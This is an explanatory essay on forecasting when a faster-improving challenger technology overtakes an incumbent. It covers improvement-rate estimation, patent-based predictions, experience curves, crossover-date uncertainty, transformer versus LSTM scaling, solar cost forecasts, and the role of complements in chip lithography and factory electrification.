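A challenger that improves faster than the incumbent will eventually draw level if both keep going at the same pace. A forecast built on this rests on three premises:

1. Rival technologies improve at different rates.
2. The rates last long enough to project forward.
3. A forecaster can measure the challenger's rate while it is still behind.

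### Whether rates differ and last

Rival ways of producing electricity have improved at different rates. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) compares three of them. Over 150 years the price of coal, adjusted for inflation, moved up and down by a factor of about three with no long-term trend. Nuclear electricity became two or three times as expensive after the 1950s. Solar modules cost about $1,910 per watt in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars, and since 1980 their price has fallen by about 10% a year. Outside energy, the rates vary even more, from about 2% a year for American milk to more than 50% for DNA sequencing.

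Rivals that share components may improve at much the same rate, as the 8-inch and 5.25-inch disk drives did.

To test whether rates last, Farmer and Lafond went back to earlier years in the data, estimated each technology's rate from six years of costs, and forecast its costs up to 20 years ahead. They did this 6,391 times. The errors grew with the length of the forecast about as fast as they would if each technology had a constant rate plus random shocks. Longer histories also gave better forecasts, at least up to 16 yearly changes. If rates changed often, the older data would have made the forecasts worse. Fewer than a third of the technologies had records long enough to test histories longer than that.

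However, Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 that showed no significant improvement over the full record, including nuclear electricity. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known which ones to drop, so the test makes improvement rates look somewhat more dependable than they are. The result also fits poorly with the spurts and long pauses that Sood and Tellis found. Part of the disagreement may come from the data, since Farmer and Lafond tracked costs, while Sood and Tellis tracked the performance of the best product, which stays flat until a better one appears. A five-year slope in record performance therefore deserves less trust than a five-year slope in cost.

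### Estimating a rate from a performance series

If performance P grows by a constant percentage each year, then P = P₀e^(kt), where P₀ is the starting level, t is time in years and k is the improvement rate. Taking logarithms gives ln P = ln P₀ + kt, a straight line with slope k. Digital camera resolution rose from 0.3 megapixels in 1994 to 5.2 megapixels in 2001, so k = (ln 5.2 − ln 0.3)/7, or about 0.41, which is growth of about 50% a year.

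With more data points, the usual method is to fit the line that minimizes the squared errors. Farmer and Lafond got better forecasts, especially over short horizons, by averaging the yearly changes and projecting from the latest value. That average depends only on the first and last points, because the values in between cancel out, so one odd year at either end distorts it.

Solar module prices show why estimating an improvement rate takes many years of data. The logarithm of the price changed by an average of −0.10 a year, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Over 33 yearly changes, the standard error of the rate is 0.15/√33, or 0.026, so the decline is clear. With only five, it would be 0.067, and a forecaster could not have ruled out that prices were flat. The real uncertainty is larger, because years with large price declines tend to follow one another.

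When a technology starts from a low level, as the first digital camera did at 0.01 megapixels, its early gains may come from fixing obvious faults. Those faults can be fixed only once, so a high percentage improvement in the first few years is weak evidence about the next ten.

The measure can also change meaning over time. A price series for television sets misses most of their progress, because the sets got much better. Solar module prices overstate the progress of solar installations, because the other parts of an installation have not become cheaper as fast as the module.

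Mixing prototypes with products can bias the measured rate of improvement in either direction. A series that starts with a laboratory record and ends with a commercial product will understate the rate, because the product also had to be affordable and reliable. The reverse order will overstate it. It is best to keep separate series for prototypes and products, and to compare each with the equivalent series for the incumbent.

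### Predicting the rate from patents

Many young technologies have no usable record of performance over time. In *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, Benson and Magee (2015) of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tried to estimate improvement rates from patents instead. They collected US patents for 28 technology domains with known improvement rates, using the overlap between two patent classification systems. The rates ranged from k = 0.03 to k = 0.65, or about 3% to 92% a year. They then compared ten features of the patents with those rates.

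The best single predictor was how often other patents cited a domain's patents within three years of publication, with a correlation of 0.76. Domains with newer patents also improved faster. A model combining these two features explained 64% of the variation in rates. The number of patents, which stood in for effort, had no statistically significant relation to the rate. (Anyone who wants the equation should take it from the *Correction* that Benson and Magee published in 2016, because the original regression table contained errors.)

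The model explains 64% of the variance in improvement rates, which is too little for comparing two rivals with similar rates. The rates in the sample had a standard deviation of 0.17, and the model's errors have a standard deviation of about 0.10. That is precise enough to distinguish a very fast domain from a slow one, but not a challenger at 0.25 from an incumbent at 0.20. After ten years, an error of 0.10 in the rate puts the performance forecast off by a factor of 2.7.

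Benson and Magee also chose their features using the same 28 domains on which they report the fit, though the main correlations held when they repeatedly split the domains in half. Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020), in *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, addressed this problem more directly by fitting on some of the data and testing on the rest. Their most reliable predictor was how central a domain's cited patents are in the whole patent citation network, and it also explained 64% of the variance.

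Researchers have since used patent centrality to estimate improvement rates for 1,757 domains, which hold about 97% of all US patents. This is a large extrapolation from the 30 domains on which the method was developed. *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* reports that most of the 30 were technologies for which the researchers could find long performance series in reputable sources. Technologies that failed early rarely leave such series, so they are probably underrepresented. Benson and Magee acknowledge a similar bias in the age of patents, because slowly improving new technologies may never attract enough development to be patented and studied. This would make new domains seem to improve faster than they do.

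They suggest that the method could work even before commercial production starts, when a forecaster would want it most, but they did not test this. The measure also needs three years of citations. *Quantifying the progress of artificial intelligence subdomains using the patent citation network* applies the centrality approach to AI methods. For neural-network designs, that approach is probably a poor substitute for direct measurement, since researchers can train two designs and compare them.

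### Improvement per year, per unit of effort and per unit of scale

A yearly improvement rate depends on both how productive the research is and how much of it people do. Suppose the incumbent and the challenger both gain 30% in performance each time cumulative research on them doubles. The incumbent's research doubles every three years, so it improves by about 9% a year. Few people work on the challenger, so its research doubles only every ten years and it improves by less than 3% a year. At those rates the challenger would never catch up. But if money arrived and its cumulative research began to double every year, it would improve by 30% a year, even though the research was no more productive than before.

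Improvement per unit of effort is therefore the better guide to a neglected technology, but it is harder to measure because much of the useful work happens in other fields. Benson and Magee note that about 90% of the patents a domain cites come from outside it. Cumulative production is easier to count, and experience curves use it to predict cost. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that forecasts from cumulative production were only slightly more accurate than forecasts from time alone. The two methods give the same forecast when production grows steadily, so this result is of little use for predicting the progress of a challenger whose funding suddenly jumps.

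Scale differs from both because it means building a larger version of the same technology. In AI, the usual measure of scale is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Two designs that perform about equally well at small scale can perform very differently at large scale.

### Transformers and LSTMs

Before the transformer, researchers commonly built language models from long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read text one piece at a time and carry a running memory forward. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters (adjustable connection strengths) for transformers and about 20 million for LSTMs. They measured loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and fitted

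L − 1.9 = A·C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is training compute, A is a constant and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can get below. The exponent α is the slope per unit of scale.

| Design | α | Loss above the floor at 10¹⁶ FLOP | Reduction from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 2.8 | 19% |
| Transformer with older components | 0.089 | 2.8 | 19% |
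| LSTM | 0.067 | 3.4 | 14% |

(The last two columns follow from the fitted curves.)

Even a small difference in α makes the compute gap widen with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Setting the two loss equations equal shows that this ratio grows with the LSTM's compute to the power 1 − 0.067/0.093, or 0.28, so it nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in that compute. By contrast, the improvements to transformers since 2017 that Gundlach and colleagues tested saved compute by roughly the same factor at every size and hardly changed the slope.

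If the two curves are extended to lower compute, they cross near 10¹³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the smallest compute in the fit. Below that point the LSTM would look like the better design. The exact figure is unreliable so far outside the data, but Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that future designs will also do worse than existing ones in small experiments and better at full size. A forecaster who saw only the small experiments would dismiss those designs.

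If a technology gains more from scale than the one it is compared with, increasing the scale can also look like progress over time. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of transformers that are trained with more compute each year but all use the same mixture-of-experts design, which runs only part of the network for each input. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it does not grow relative to ordinary transformers, over which their advantage stays at about a factor of two.

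The exact slopes are uncertain. The experiments were small, using eight graphics processors for three days, and the conclusions about 2023 models extend the curves to roughly a million times the smallest compute in the fit. The central estimate is that algorithmic changes since the LSTM had made training 3,360 times as efficient at 2023 compute levels. With the curves held in place at 10¹⁶ FLOP, that figure would fall to 485 if the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller, and rise to 35,860 if it were 25% larger. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap.

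Earlier studies disagree about whether designs differ in slope. Gundlach and colleagues cite two, from 2017 and 2022, that found little difference, and one from 2021 that found a steeper slope for transformers in speech. A widening gap between LSTMs and transformers seems likely to be real, since it appeared within the tested range, but its size at the scale of current models is much less certain.

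Researchers have been wrong about such slopes before. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) estimated how best to divide extra compute between a larger model and more training text. Its formula implied that with ten times the compute, the model should be about 5.4 times as large and trained on 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each. Later researchers traced the error partly to the small size of the 2020 models and partly to how Kaplan's team had counted parameters and set up training.

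### When a steeper slope should change a forecast

If the answer to most of these questions is yes, a forecaster should treat a steeper slope as a reason to move away from the 40% base rate. A later section applies the same questions to the transformer's current rivals.

- Do both series use the same measure, and do they compare products with products or prototypes with prototypes?
- Is the difference between the slopes at least twice its standard error? For two independent series, that error is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors.
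- Is the challenger still steeper if the first few years are left out? If not, the low starting point may explain the whole difference.
- Would the challenger still be steeper per unit of effort? A burst of funding can raise the yearly rate for a while and then end.
- For a slope with scale, did someone test both designs at several sizes, ideally across a hundredfold range of compute, and tune them with equal care? The gap should move in the same direction at nearly every step.
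- Is the scale at which the challenger would win one that somebody could plausibly build?
- Is there room to continue? A steep slope is worth little if a known physical limit would stop the challenger below the incumbent's present level.

An improvement rate predicted only from patents justifies a small adjustment to the forecast, and only when the predicted difference between the technologies is large. The adjustment should be much larger if the challenger has measurably improved faster than the incumbent for 15 years on the measure buyers care about, even if it is still far behind.

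## Calculating a crossover date and its uncertainty

When two technologies each improve by a constant percentage a year, the crossover date depends on how far behind the challenger is and how much faster it improves. Write P_I and P_C for the present performance of the incumbent and the challenger, and k_I and k_C for their improvement rates. After t years they are level if

P_C e^(k_C t) = P_I e^(k_I t)

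Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for t gives

t = ln(P_I/P_C) / (k_C − k_I)

The rates are logarithmic, so growth of 50% a year is ln 1.5, or 0.405. The same formula works for costs, with the challenger's cost divided by the incumbent's in the numerator and the two rates of decline in the denominator. If the incumbent is improving faster, t is negative and the challenger falls further behind every year.

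### Two dates for the 8-inch drive

In the figures from Christensen (1993), in *The Rigid Disk Drive Industry*, the 8-inch drive started from 20 MB in 1978 and grew 50% a year, against 219 MB and 17% for the median mainframe. The demand crossover is then

t = ln(219/20) / (ln 1.5 − ln 1.17) = 2.39/0.248 = 9.6 years

That puts the crossover in the second half of 1987, but 8-inch drives were already replacing 14-inch drives in lower-end mainframes by the mid-1980s. At the same growth rates, the average 8-inch drive of 1986 held about 513 MB, and the median mainframe came with about 769 MB. A drive with two-thirds of the median capacity was probably enough for many of the smaller machines, which would help explain why they switched before the calculated date.

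For the performance crossover the target is the 14-inch drive itself, at 350 MB in 1978 and growing 22% a year. The answer is 13.9 years, or about 1992. All of these growth rates come from looking back over the whole period, though. A forecaster in 1978 would have had to guess them, and the guess matters a great deal:

| Yearly growth of 8-inch capacity | Meets the median mainframe | Passes the 14-inch drive |
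|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1985.6 | 1988.6 |
| 50% | 1987.6 | 1991.9 |
| 40% | 1991.3 | 1998.8 |
| 30% | 2000.7 | 2023.1 |

Ten extra points of growth bring the performance crossover forward by about three years, while ten fewer push it back by seven and twenty fewer by 31. This is because the calculation divides by the difference in rates, and dividing by a number close to zero gives a very large result. A sensible range around a crossover date therefore extends further on the late side than the early one.

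Errors in the starting level matter less, because the crossover date depends on the logarithm of the ratio. The 8-inch drives of 1979 included models of 10, 20, 30 and 40 MB, according to the Computer History Museum's *1979*, so a forecaster could easily have started from double or half the correct figure. That error would have moved the calculated date of the demand crossover by 2.8 years and that of the performance crossover by 3.4 years.

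### Experience curves

The crossover formula treats improvement as something that comes with the passing of time. Theodore Wright proposed a different driver in 1936, after studying the production of aeroplanes. In his account, the cost of making one falls by a roughly fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Economists call this relation an experience curve, or Wright's law:

C = B x^(−w)

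Wright's law is C = Bx^(−w), where C is the unit cost, x is the total number of units made to date, B is a constant, and w sets how fast the cost falls. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so a 20% fall per doubling corresponds to a w of 0.32. Ford's Model T followed the law quite well for a time, according to *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010). In this literature, "Moore's law" means that the cost of a technology, not just chips, falls by a constant percentage per year.

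Take an invented challenger that costs four times as much as an incumbent whose cost is flat. The challenger's cost falls 20% per doubling. The number of doublings it needs is

n = ln 4 / (−ln 0.8) = 6.2

Its makers must therefore raise cumulative output by a factor of 2^6.2, or about 74. That takes ln 74/ln 1.3, or about 16 years, if cumulative output grows 30% a year, and about 31 years if it grows 15% a year.

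The incumbent may have an experience curve too, but its makers have already produced so many units that the next doubling is a long way off. If its cost also falls 20% per doubling but its cumulative output grows only 3% a year, its cost falls by a little under 1% a year, and the crossover moves from 16.4 years to 18.5. A challenger with a short production history has an advantage, because 74 times a small cumulative output may still be a modest amount.

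Wright's law and Moore's law are easy to convert into each other when production grows steadily. If cumulative output grows at a logarithmic rate g, cost falls at a yearly rate of w times g. In the invented case that is 0.32 × 0.26, or about 0.084, which gives the same 16.4 years in the crossover formula. The conversion also works for solar modules. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* reports a w of 0.38 and a growth rate of 0.318 for their cumulative output, and the product, 0.121, matches the rate at which their price fell.

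Moore's law and Wright's law give different crossover dates when output growth changes. Suppose the challenger's cumulative output grows 30% a year for ten years and then only 10% a year. The crossover moves from 16 years away to almost 28 under Wright's law but doesn't change under Moore's law.

The traditional figure of 20% per doubling deserves some suspicion, because the early examples behind it almost surely come from a biased sample, according to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*. Among the 51 technologies in that study, the fall per doubling was about 45% for transistors, 23% for solar modules and only 5% for wind turbines. At 5%, the invented challenger would need some 27 doublings, or about 140 million times its present cumulative output, so in practice it would never catch up.

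Increased production may not be what causes the cost to fall. People buy more of something when it gets cheaper, so falling costs may instead cause production to rise. Research spending also lowers costs, and some technologies improved significantly before anyone made many of them. The cause makes little difference to a forecast that assumes everything carries on as before, but it matters a lot to a government that wants to know whether buying more of the challenger will bring the crossover forward.

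### How accurate such forecasts have been

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six cost formulas on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. It fitted each formula to the data before a given year, forecast costs for later years and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. One formula, which combined time with cumulative production, fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that it was dropped. The other five produced 37,745 forecast errors, or about 7,500 each. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. Another formula with an extra variable did worse at long range, so more complicated curves didn't help, at least on series this short.

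Their headline result is that the square root of the logarithmic error grows by about 2.5% a year. Converted back into costs, the typical forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and 2.8 after twenty, which is much larger than an error of 2.5% a year.

Farmer and Lafond worked out why errors grow as they do. In their simplest model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock with standard deviation K. A forecaster who estimates the constant from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead should expect a squared error of about

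K² (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, and the second from error in the estimated rate. Because the second grows with the square of τ, it becomes the larger term in long forecasts from short records. For a ten-year forecast from five yearly changes, the terms are 10 and 20, so two-thirds of the squared error comes from the rate. With 33 yearly changes, they are 10 and 3.

The squared errors in the data were about twice what this formula implies, because a good or bad year tends to be followed by another like it. Farmer and Lafond corrected for this, and the corrected formula matched the errors well at horizons up to 20 years. They also found that the fastest-improving technologies are the least predictable. On their fitted line, K is about 0.02 plus three-quarters of the improvement rate, so a technology whose cost falls at a rate of 0.10 has a K near 0.10, and one at 0.50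 has a K near 0.40. A forecaster with only a few years of data on a challenger can use this line to estimate K instead of measuring it directly.

The slight advantage that *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* found for Wright's law is less impressive than it looks, because the forecasts assume that future production is already known. Knowing cumulative production adds little to knowing the year, because summing yearly production smooths out its fluctuations, and the total grows at a nearly steady exponential rate.

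These three tests are not fully independent. Farmer is an author of all three, and they draw largely on the same database, which consists of technologies that someone had already considered worth plotting.

### From a date to a probability

With an error formula, a forecaster can give a probability for each year instead of a single crossover year. In Farmer and Lafond's example, solar modules compete with a hypothetical rival that costs a third as much in 2013 and whose cost has no trend. Module prices fall at a rate of 0.10 a year, so the crossover formula gives (ln 3)/0.10, or 11 years, which puts the crossover in 2024.

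The gap between the two log costs in any later year has a bell-shaped distribution. Its centre starts at −ln 3 and moves 0.10 a year in favour of solar, and its width follows from the error formula. The probability that solar is cheaper is the part of the distribution above zero. With the published values for solar (K = 0.15 and m = 33, plus the correction for runs of good and bad years), the calculation gives:

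| Year | Probability that solar is cheaper, if the rival's cost never changes | If the rival's cost is as volatile as solar's |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 10% | 18% |
| 2024 | 50% | 50% |
| 2030 | 72% | 66% |
| 2040 | 87% | 79% |

In the calculated crossover year, solar has an even chance of being ahead of its rival. Six years later, the chance that it is still behind is more than one in four, even though the forecast uses 33 years of price changes. If the rival's price were more volatile, the even-odds year would stay the same, but the probabilities before and after it would be closer to 50%.

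These are the probabilities that solar is cheaper *in* the given year. The probability that it has been cheaper at some point *by* then is somewhat higher, because solar may become cheaper and then become more expensive again.

For dates far enough in the future, the probability in the first column rises to nearly 100%, well above the base rate of about 40% for technologies that start behind. This is partly because the calculation applies only to challengers that have improved measurably for years, and many never get that far. The calculation also allows for fluctuations in the trend but hardly for a permanent end to improvement. A rough correction is to assign a separate probability to the improvement stopping. If that is 20%, and a stalled challenger never overtakes, the 72% for 2030 becomes 58%. The 20% is a judgement. It happens to match the share of technologies that Farmer and Lafond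 excluded for not improving, but those include crude oil and maize, which are poor comparisons for a young challenger.

### Solar forecasts and what happened

Solar power is a well-documented case of forecasters underestimating a challenger. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) examined 2,905 projections of how fast the investment cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. Nine teams had produced them with integrated assessment models, which represent the economy, energy and climate together and inform international climate policy. On average, the teams projected that the cost would fall by 2.6% a year, and none of the projections reached 6%. It actually fell by 15% a year.

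Compounded over the decade to 2020, the average projected decline in solar system costs came to 23%, and even the fastest came to less than 46%. Costs actually fell by 80%. Had they followed the average projection, a solar system in 2020 would have cost almost four times as much.

Extending the trend would have been more accurate, but it would still have overestimated the cost. Solar costs had been dropping by roughly 10% a year for decades. Ten more years at that rate would have cut them by 65%, giving a 2020 forecast about 1.8 times the actual cost. An error of that size is unremarkable for a series as volatile as module prices, since it is within one standard deviation on Farmer and Lafond's formula.

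The modelling teams used experience curves, but they added limits on how fast solar could spread and floors below which its cost could not fall. They did this because in these models a lower cost leads to more building, which lowers the cost again, and without constraints the models would project a switch to solar faster than anyone could build it. But the floors were guesses, and actual costs repeatedly fell below them. Way and colleagues know of no evidence for cost floors and leave them out. They concede, fairly, that modellers do not intend such projections as forecasts, although governments have used them to judge what climate policy would cost.

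Their own forecasts have much wider ranges. If the world replaces fossil fuels by about 2050, their 95% range for the cost of solar electricity that year is roughly $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour, a factor of 20. When they tested the method on past data for solar, wind and batteries, most of the later costs were within the forecast ranges. But that test again used actual deployment, and it covered technologies already known for getting cheaper.

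A forecast by Nagy and colleagues shows how much the crossover date still depends on the choice of measure. Using data up to 2009, they projected that electricity from household solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030. Coal power cost about 5 cents at the plant, a price that household solar would reach in late 2021. Electricity from large solar plants costs about two-thirds as much as household solar, so it would reach that price around 2018. Neither estimate includes the cost of storing electricity for the night.

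Forecasts of challengers have been too optimistic as well as too cautious. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review, describes a test on six energy technologies in which both experts and models tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred. But for several decades forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three, according to Farmer and Lafond. In their own sample, progress at horizons beyond 11 years was slightly slower than the trend implied. A forecaster who adds a few points to a challenger's rate because of solar is correcting for one well-known case.

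### Common errors

A crossover date means very little when the two growth rates are nearly equal. If 8-inch capacity had grown 25% a year against 22% for 14-inch drives, the formula would give 118 years. With 8-inch growth of 26% it would give 89 years, and with 24% it would give 176. When the difference in rates is less than about twice its standard error, it is better to give the probability of a crossover by a chosen year instead of a central date.

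Forecasters also wrongly assume that the incumbent won't improve. A forecaster in 1978 who calculated when 8-inch drives would reach the 350 MB that 14-inch drives then held would have got a crossover date of 1985 instead of 1992. Demand can be wrongly held constant too. Assuming that the median mainframe will always need 219 MB makes 8-inch drives appear to meet that need almost four years too early.

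Incomplete production records are a common source of error in experience curves. If a manufacturer made 1,000 units before the records begin and 1,000 since, the next 1,000 appear to double cumulative production but increase it by only half. The cost reduction per doubling then looks smaller than it is. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* estimates the missing output from the growth rate in the years on record, but describes this correction as largely untested.

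The easiest mistake to make is to assume a rate of production growth and then treat the resulting crossover date as a finding. The hypothetical challenger reaches crossover in 16 years only if customers buy 73 times as many units as its makers have produced so far, while it still costs more than the incumbent. Early solar cells had such customers because satellite builders needed them at almost any price, but many challengers have none.

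Production is also harder to extrapolate than cost. Farmer and Lafond noted in 2015 that if solar energy kept growing at its past rate, it could supply 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027. In 2026 it is still far below that share, even though its cost fell faster than the trend. Before using an experience curve, a forecaster should therefore write down who will buy the output, and repeat the calculation with half the growth.

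## Checking the complements a new technology needs

A technology can outperform its rival and still take years to win customers, because they need to use it with other products that may not be ready. In 1988 chipmakers could buy a new kind of machine for printing circuits that printed finer lines than their best existing machine, but it did not outsell the older kind until 1998. Chipmakers had no suitable light-sensitive chemical to use with it, and developing one took several more years.

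### Performance as developed and performance as used

*Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution* (Adner and Kapoor, 2016) explains such delays by distinguishing two kinds of performance. Performance as developed is what a product can do by itself. It depends on the design and the components, the parts the manufacturer builds in. Performance as used is what the customer gets, which also depends on the complements the customer has to add. An electric car's battery is a component, and a charging station is a complement.

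In his interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Kapoor compared the problem to having an excellent new camera when only poor film is on sale. Researchers can easily miss this problem in a laboratory test because they can often make the small amount of good film they need.

The old technology has components and complements too, and these may still be improving. Cleaner fuels and better engines, for example, have helped petrol cars. Adner and Kapoor therefore ask two questions, which together give four regimes:

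| Are the new technology's complements ready? | Can the old technology's surroundings still improve? | Name of the regime | Predicted pace | Their example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Creative destruction | Fastest | Inkjet against dot-matrix printers |
| Yes | Yes | Robust coexistence | Intermediate | Hybrid against petrol engines |
| No | No | Resilience illusion | Very slow, then very fast | Satellite navigation against paper maps |
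| No | Yes | Robust resilience | Slowest | Radio tags against bar codes |

When a new technology's complements are missing, the old technology keeps a high market share whether or not it can improve. Adner and Kapoor expect market size to distinguish the two cases, with the old technology's sales continuing to grow if it is still improving and stalling if it isn't. An old technology that has stopped improving will keep its lead only until somebody supplies the missing complement.

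### Ten contests in chip lithography

Lithography is the step in chipmaking that prints the circuit pattern. A tool shines light through a mask, which works like a stencil, onto a silicon wafer coated with resist, a chemical film that changes in the places the light hits. The light source and lens are components of the tool, while the mask and resist are complements, because chipmakers themselves combine them with the tool.

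Adner and Kapoor studied all ten new generations of tools that went on sale between 1972 and 2009, including the failures. They interviewed 32 industry experts for an average of two hours each, and collected sales figures and specifications. They measured pace as the time from a generation's first commercial sale until it overtook, in the market, the generation that was dominant when it arrived.

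Every new generation of chipmaking tools started ahead on resolution, the size of the smallest feature a tool can print. Chipmakers clearly cared about resolution, since it alone explains 88% of the variation in tool prices.

Adner and Kapoor judged whether the complements were ready by counting articles about mask and resist problems in the leading trade journal. They put a generation in the "not ready" group if it had more than the average of 4.6 articles. They judged whether the old generation could improve by measuring how much its best tools improved after the new one arrived.

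| New generation | Old generation | Masks and resists ready? | Could the old generation improve much? | Years to market crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity | Contact | Yes | No | 2 |
| Projection | Proximity | Yes | No | 2 |
| 193 nm immersion | 193 nm | Yes | No | 4 |
| G-line | Projection | Yes | No | 5 |
| I-line | G-line | Yes | Yes | 7 |
| 248 nm | I-line | No | Yes | 11 |
| 193 nm | 248 nm | No | Yes | 11 |
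| 157 nm | 193 nm | No | Yes | Never |
| Electron-beam | Projection | No | No | Never |
| X-ray | Projection | No | No | Never |

(The numbers in the names are wavelengths in nanometres, or billionths of a metre. The counts include the year of first sale, so the I-line's seven years run from 1985 to 1991.)

Whether masks and resists were ready separates the faster wins from the other contests almost completely. All five generations with ready complements won within seven years, and none of the other five won in fewer than 11. Whether the old generation could still improve predicts less. Where it could hardly improve, four challengers won within five years and two never won. Adner and Kapoor argue that a forecaster needs to ask both questions, but the support for the second is thin. It comes mainly from the I-line, which had ready complements and still took seven years.

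The pattern of "very slow, then very fast" did not appear in these ten contests. Neither electron-beam nor X-ray tools overtook projection tools, because the G-line arrived first and replaced them all. Adner and Kapoor count this as partial support, since projection proved easy to displace.

### Fast, failed and slow cases

The 193 nm immersion tool of 2005 succeeded quickly because it used the same wavelength as the tools before it, so chipmakers could keep their masks and resists with minor changes. It had liquid between the lens and the wafer, where earlier tools had air, and its makers found the flow of that liquid hard to control.

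X-ray tools, by contrast, needed both a new kind of mask and a new resist. They had no lens to shrink the image, so the mask had to carry the pattern at its final size. IBM and the Japanese telephone company NTT worked on this approach for years. They gave up after concluding that they could not solve the problems of making the masks, according to *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024).

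Electron-beam tools are a less clear example of missing complements. They draw the pattern directly on the wafer and need no mask, but they did need new resists. They also took up to ten hours per wafer, almost ten times as long as tools that used light. This slowness was a fault in the tool itself rather than in a complement, and a forecaster who compared only resolution would have missed it.

The 248 nm tool is the machine from the start of this section. Existing resists could not absorb enough light at its wavelength, so chipmakers had to wait for a new type called chemically amplified resist. The first conference paper on the problem appeared in 1984, four years before the tool went on sale. The number of such papers per year peaked in 1994, then fell sharply as sales of the tool took off.

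Meanwhile the I-line got better. A standard formula explains how an old tool can improve without changing its light:

R = k₁λ/NA

R is the smallest feature the tool can print, λ is the wavelength and NA (numerical aperture) rises with the size of the lens. The factor k₁ depends mainly on the mask and the resist. Going from the I-line's 365 nm to 248 nm reduces R by 32% if nothing else changes. Phase shifting, a new mask technique, reduced the I-line's smallest features from 500 nm to 350 nm, or by 30%. A better complement thus shrank the old tool's features nearly as much as the shorter wavelength alone would have.

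Old generations of lithography tools improved for several reasons. Canon kept enlarging the lenses of its G-line tools while its rival Nikon moved to the I-line. Research on lens materials for 157 nm tools also produced better lenses for 193 nm tools, the generation that 157 nm was meant to replace. And when resist problems delayed the 193 nm tool, the whole industry moved research money back to 248 nm. In its 1991 plan, the industry had expected 248 nm tools to reach their limit at 250 nm features in 1996, but by 2001 they were printing 130 nm features.

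### Extreme-ultraviolet lithography as a later test

Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) tools, the next major generation, use 13.5 nm light, according to Sandia's *Decades of innovation*. Air and glass absorb this light, so the tool works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. The mask has to reflect light rather than let it through, and the resist has to respond to the new wavelength. A forecaster using the table of regimes would have concluded that the complements were not ready and predicted a slow replacement.

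EUV lithography was slow to reach products. The Dutch company ASML, the only maker of EUV tools, shipped the first ones that it described as ready for production in 2013, and the first devices with chips made on them went on sale six years later, in 2019. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* counts ASML's tools as "pre-commercial" from as early as 2006, which would make the wait 13 years. Neither figure is directly comparable with the table above, because 2019 is the date of the first products, not of a market crossover.

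EUV is only a weak test of the theory because the tool itself was also extremely hard to build. It makes its light by firing lasers at 50,000 droplets of tin per second. These dates alone don't show how much of the delay came from the tool and how much from masks and resists.

Researchers called the approach soft X-ray projection lithography until 1993, when they renamed it extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, partly to dissociate it from the X-ray tools that had failed. Unlike those tools, EUV uses mirrors that shrink the image, so the pattern on the mask can be larger than the finished circuit, which makes the mask easier to produce. A forecaster who had rejected X-ray lithography because of its masks should have reconsidered when this design appeared.

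### Factory electrification

The missing complement can also be a building or a way of organizing work. Nineteenth-century factories ran their machines from one steam engine or water wheel, which turned long shafts under the ceiling. Belts connected the shafts to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and friction wasted much of the power.

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) dates the first electric motor in a factory to about 1883. The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* reports that motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900.

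At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else. In a textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. From the mid-1890s some owners split their machines into groups, each with a short shaft and its own motor. Later they gave every machine its own motor. Factories no longer needed heavy overhead shafting or several floors close to one engine, so owners could put up light, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order the work was done.

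In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economist Paul David used this history to explain why computers had not yet raised measured productivity. He argued that the large gains from electricity came only after owners redesigned their factories around it. Devine's figures are consistent with that timing. Output per hour in American manufacturing grew 1.3% a year before 1919 and 3.1% a year afterwards, and output per unit of capital began to rise after falling for decades. David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999) also connects the acceleration to new factories that were built around electric power and needed less fixed capital for the same output.

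However, electricity had already replaced steam as the main source of factory power by 1920, when the productivity gains were only beginning. The lack of suitable buildings therefore delayed the full benefit of electric motors more than it delayed the switch from steam. A motor could turn the old shafts, so factories could buy one without rebuilding. Cost also caused part of the early delay. In 1891 electricity was usually cheaper for users who needed little power, but steam was still cheaper for large factories.

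### How to date the complements

1. List everything users must supply to get a result from the new technology. The list should include skills, buildings and permits as well as equipment. Some complements come from industries with other customers in mind, as graphics processors and large datasets did for neural networks.
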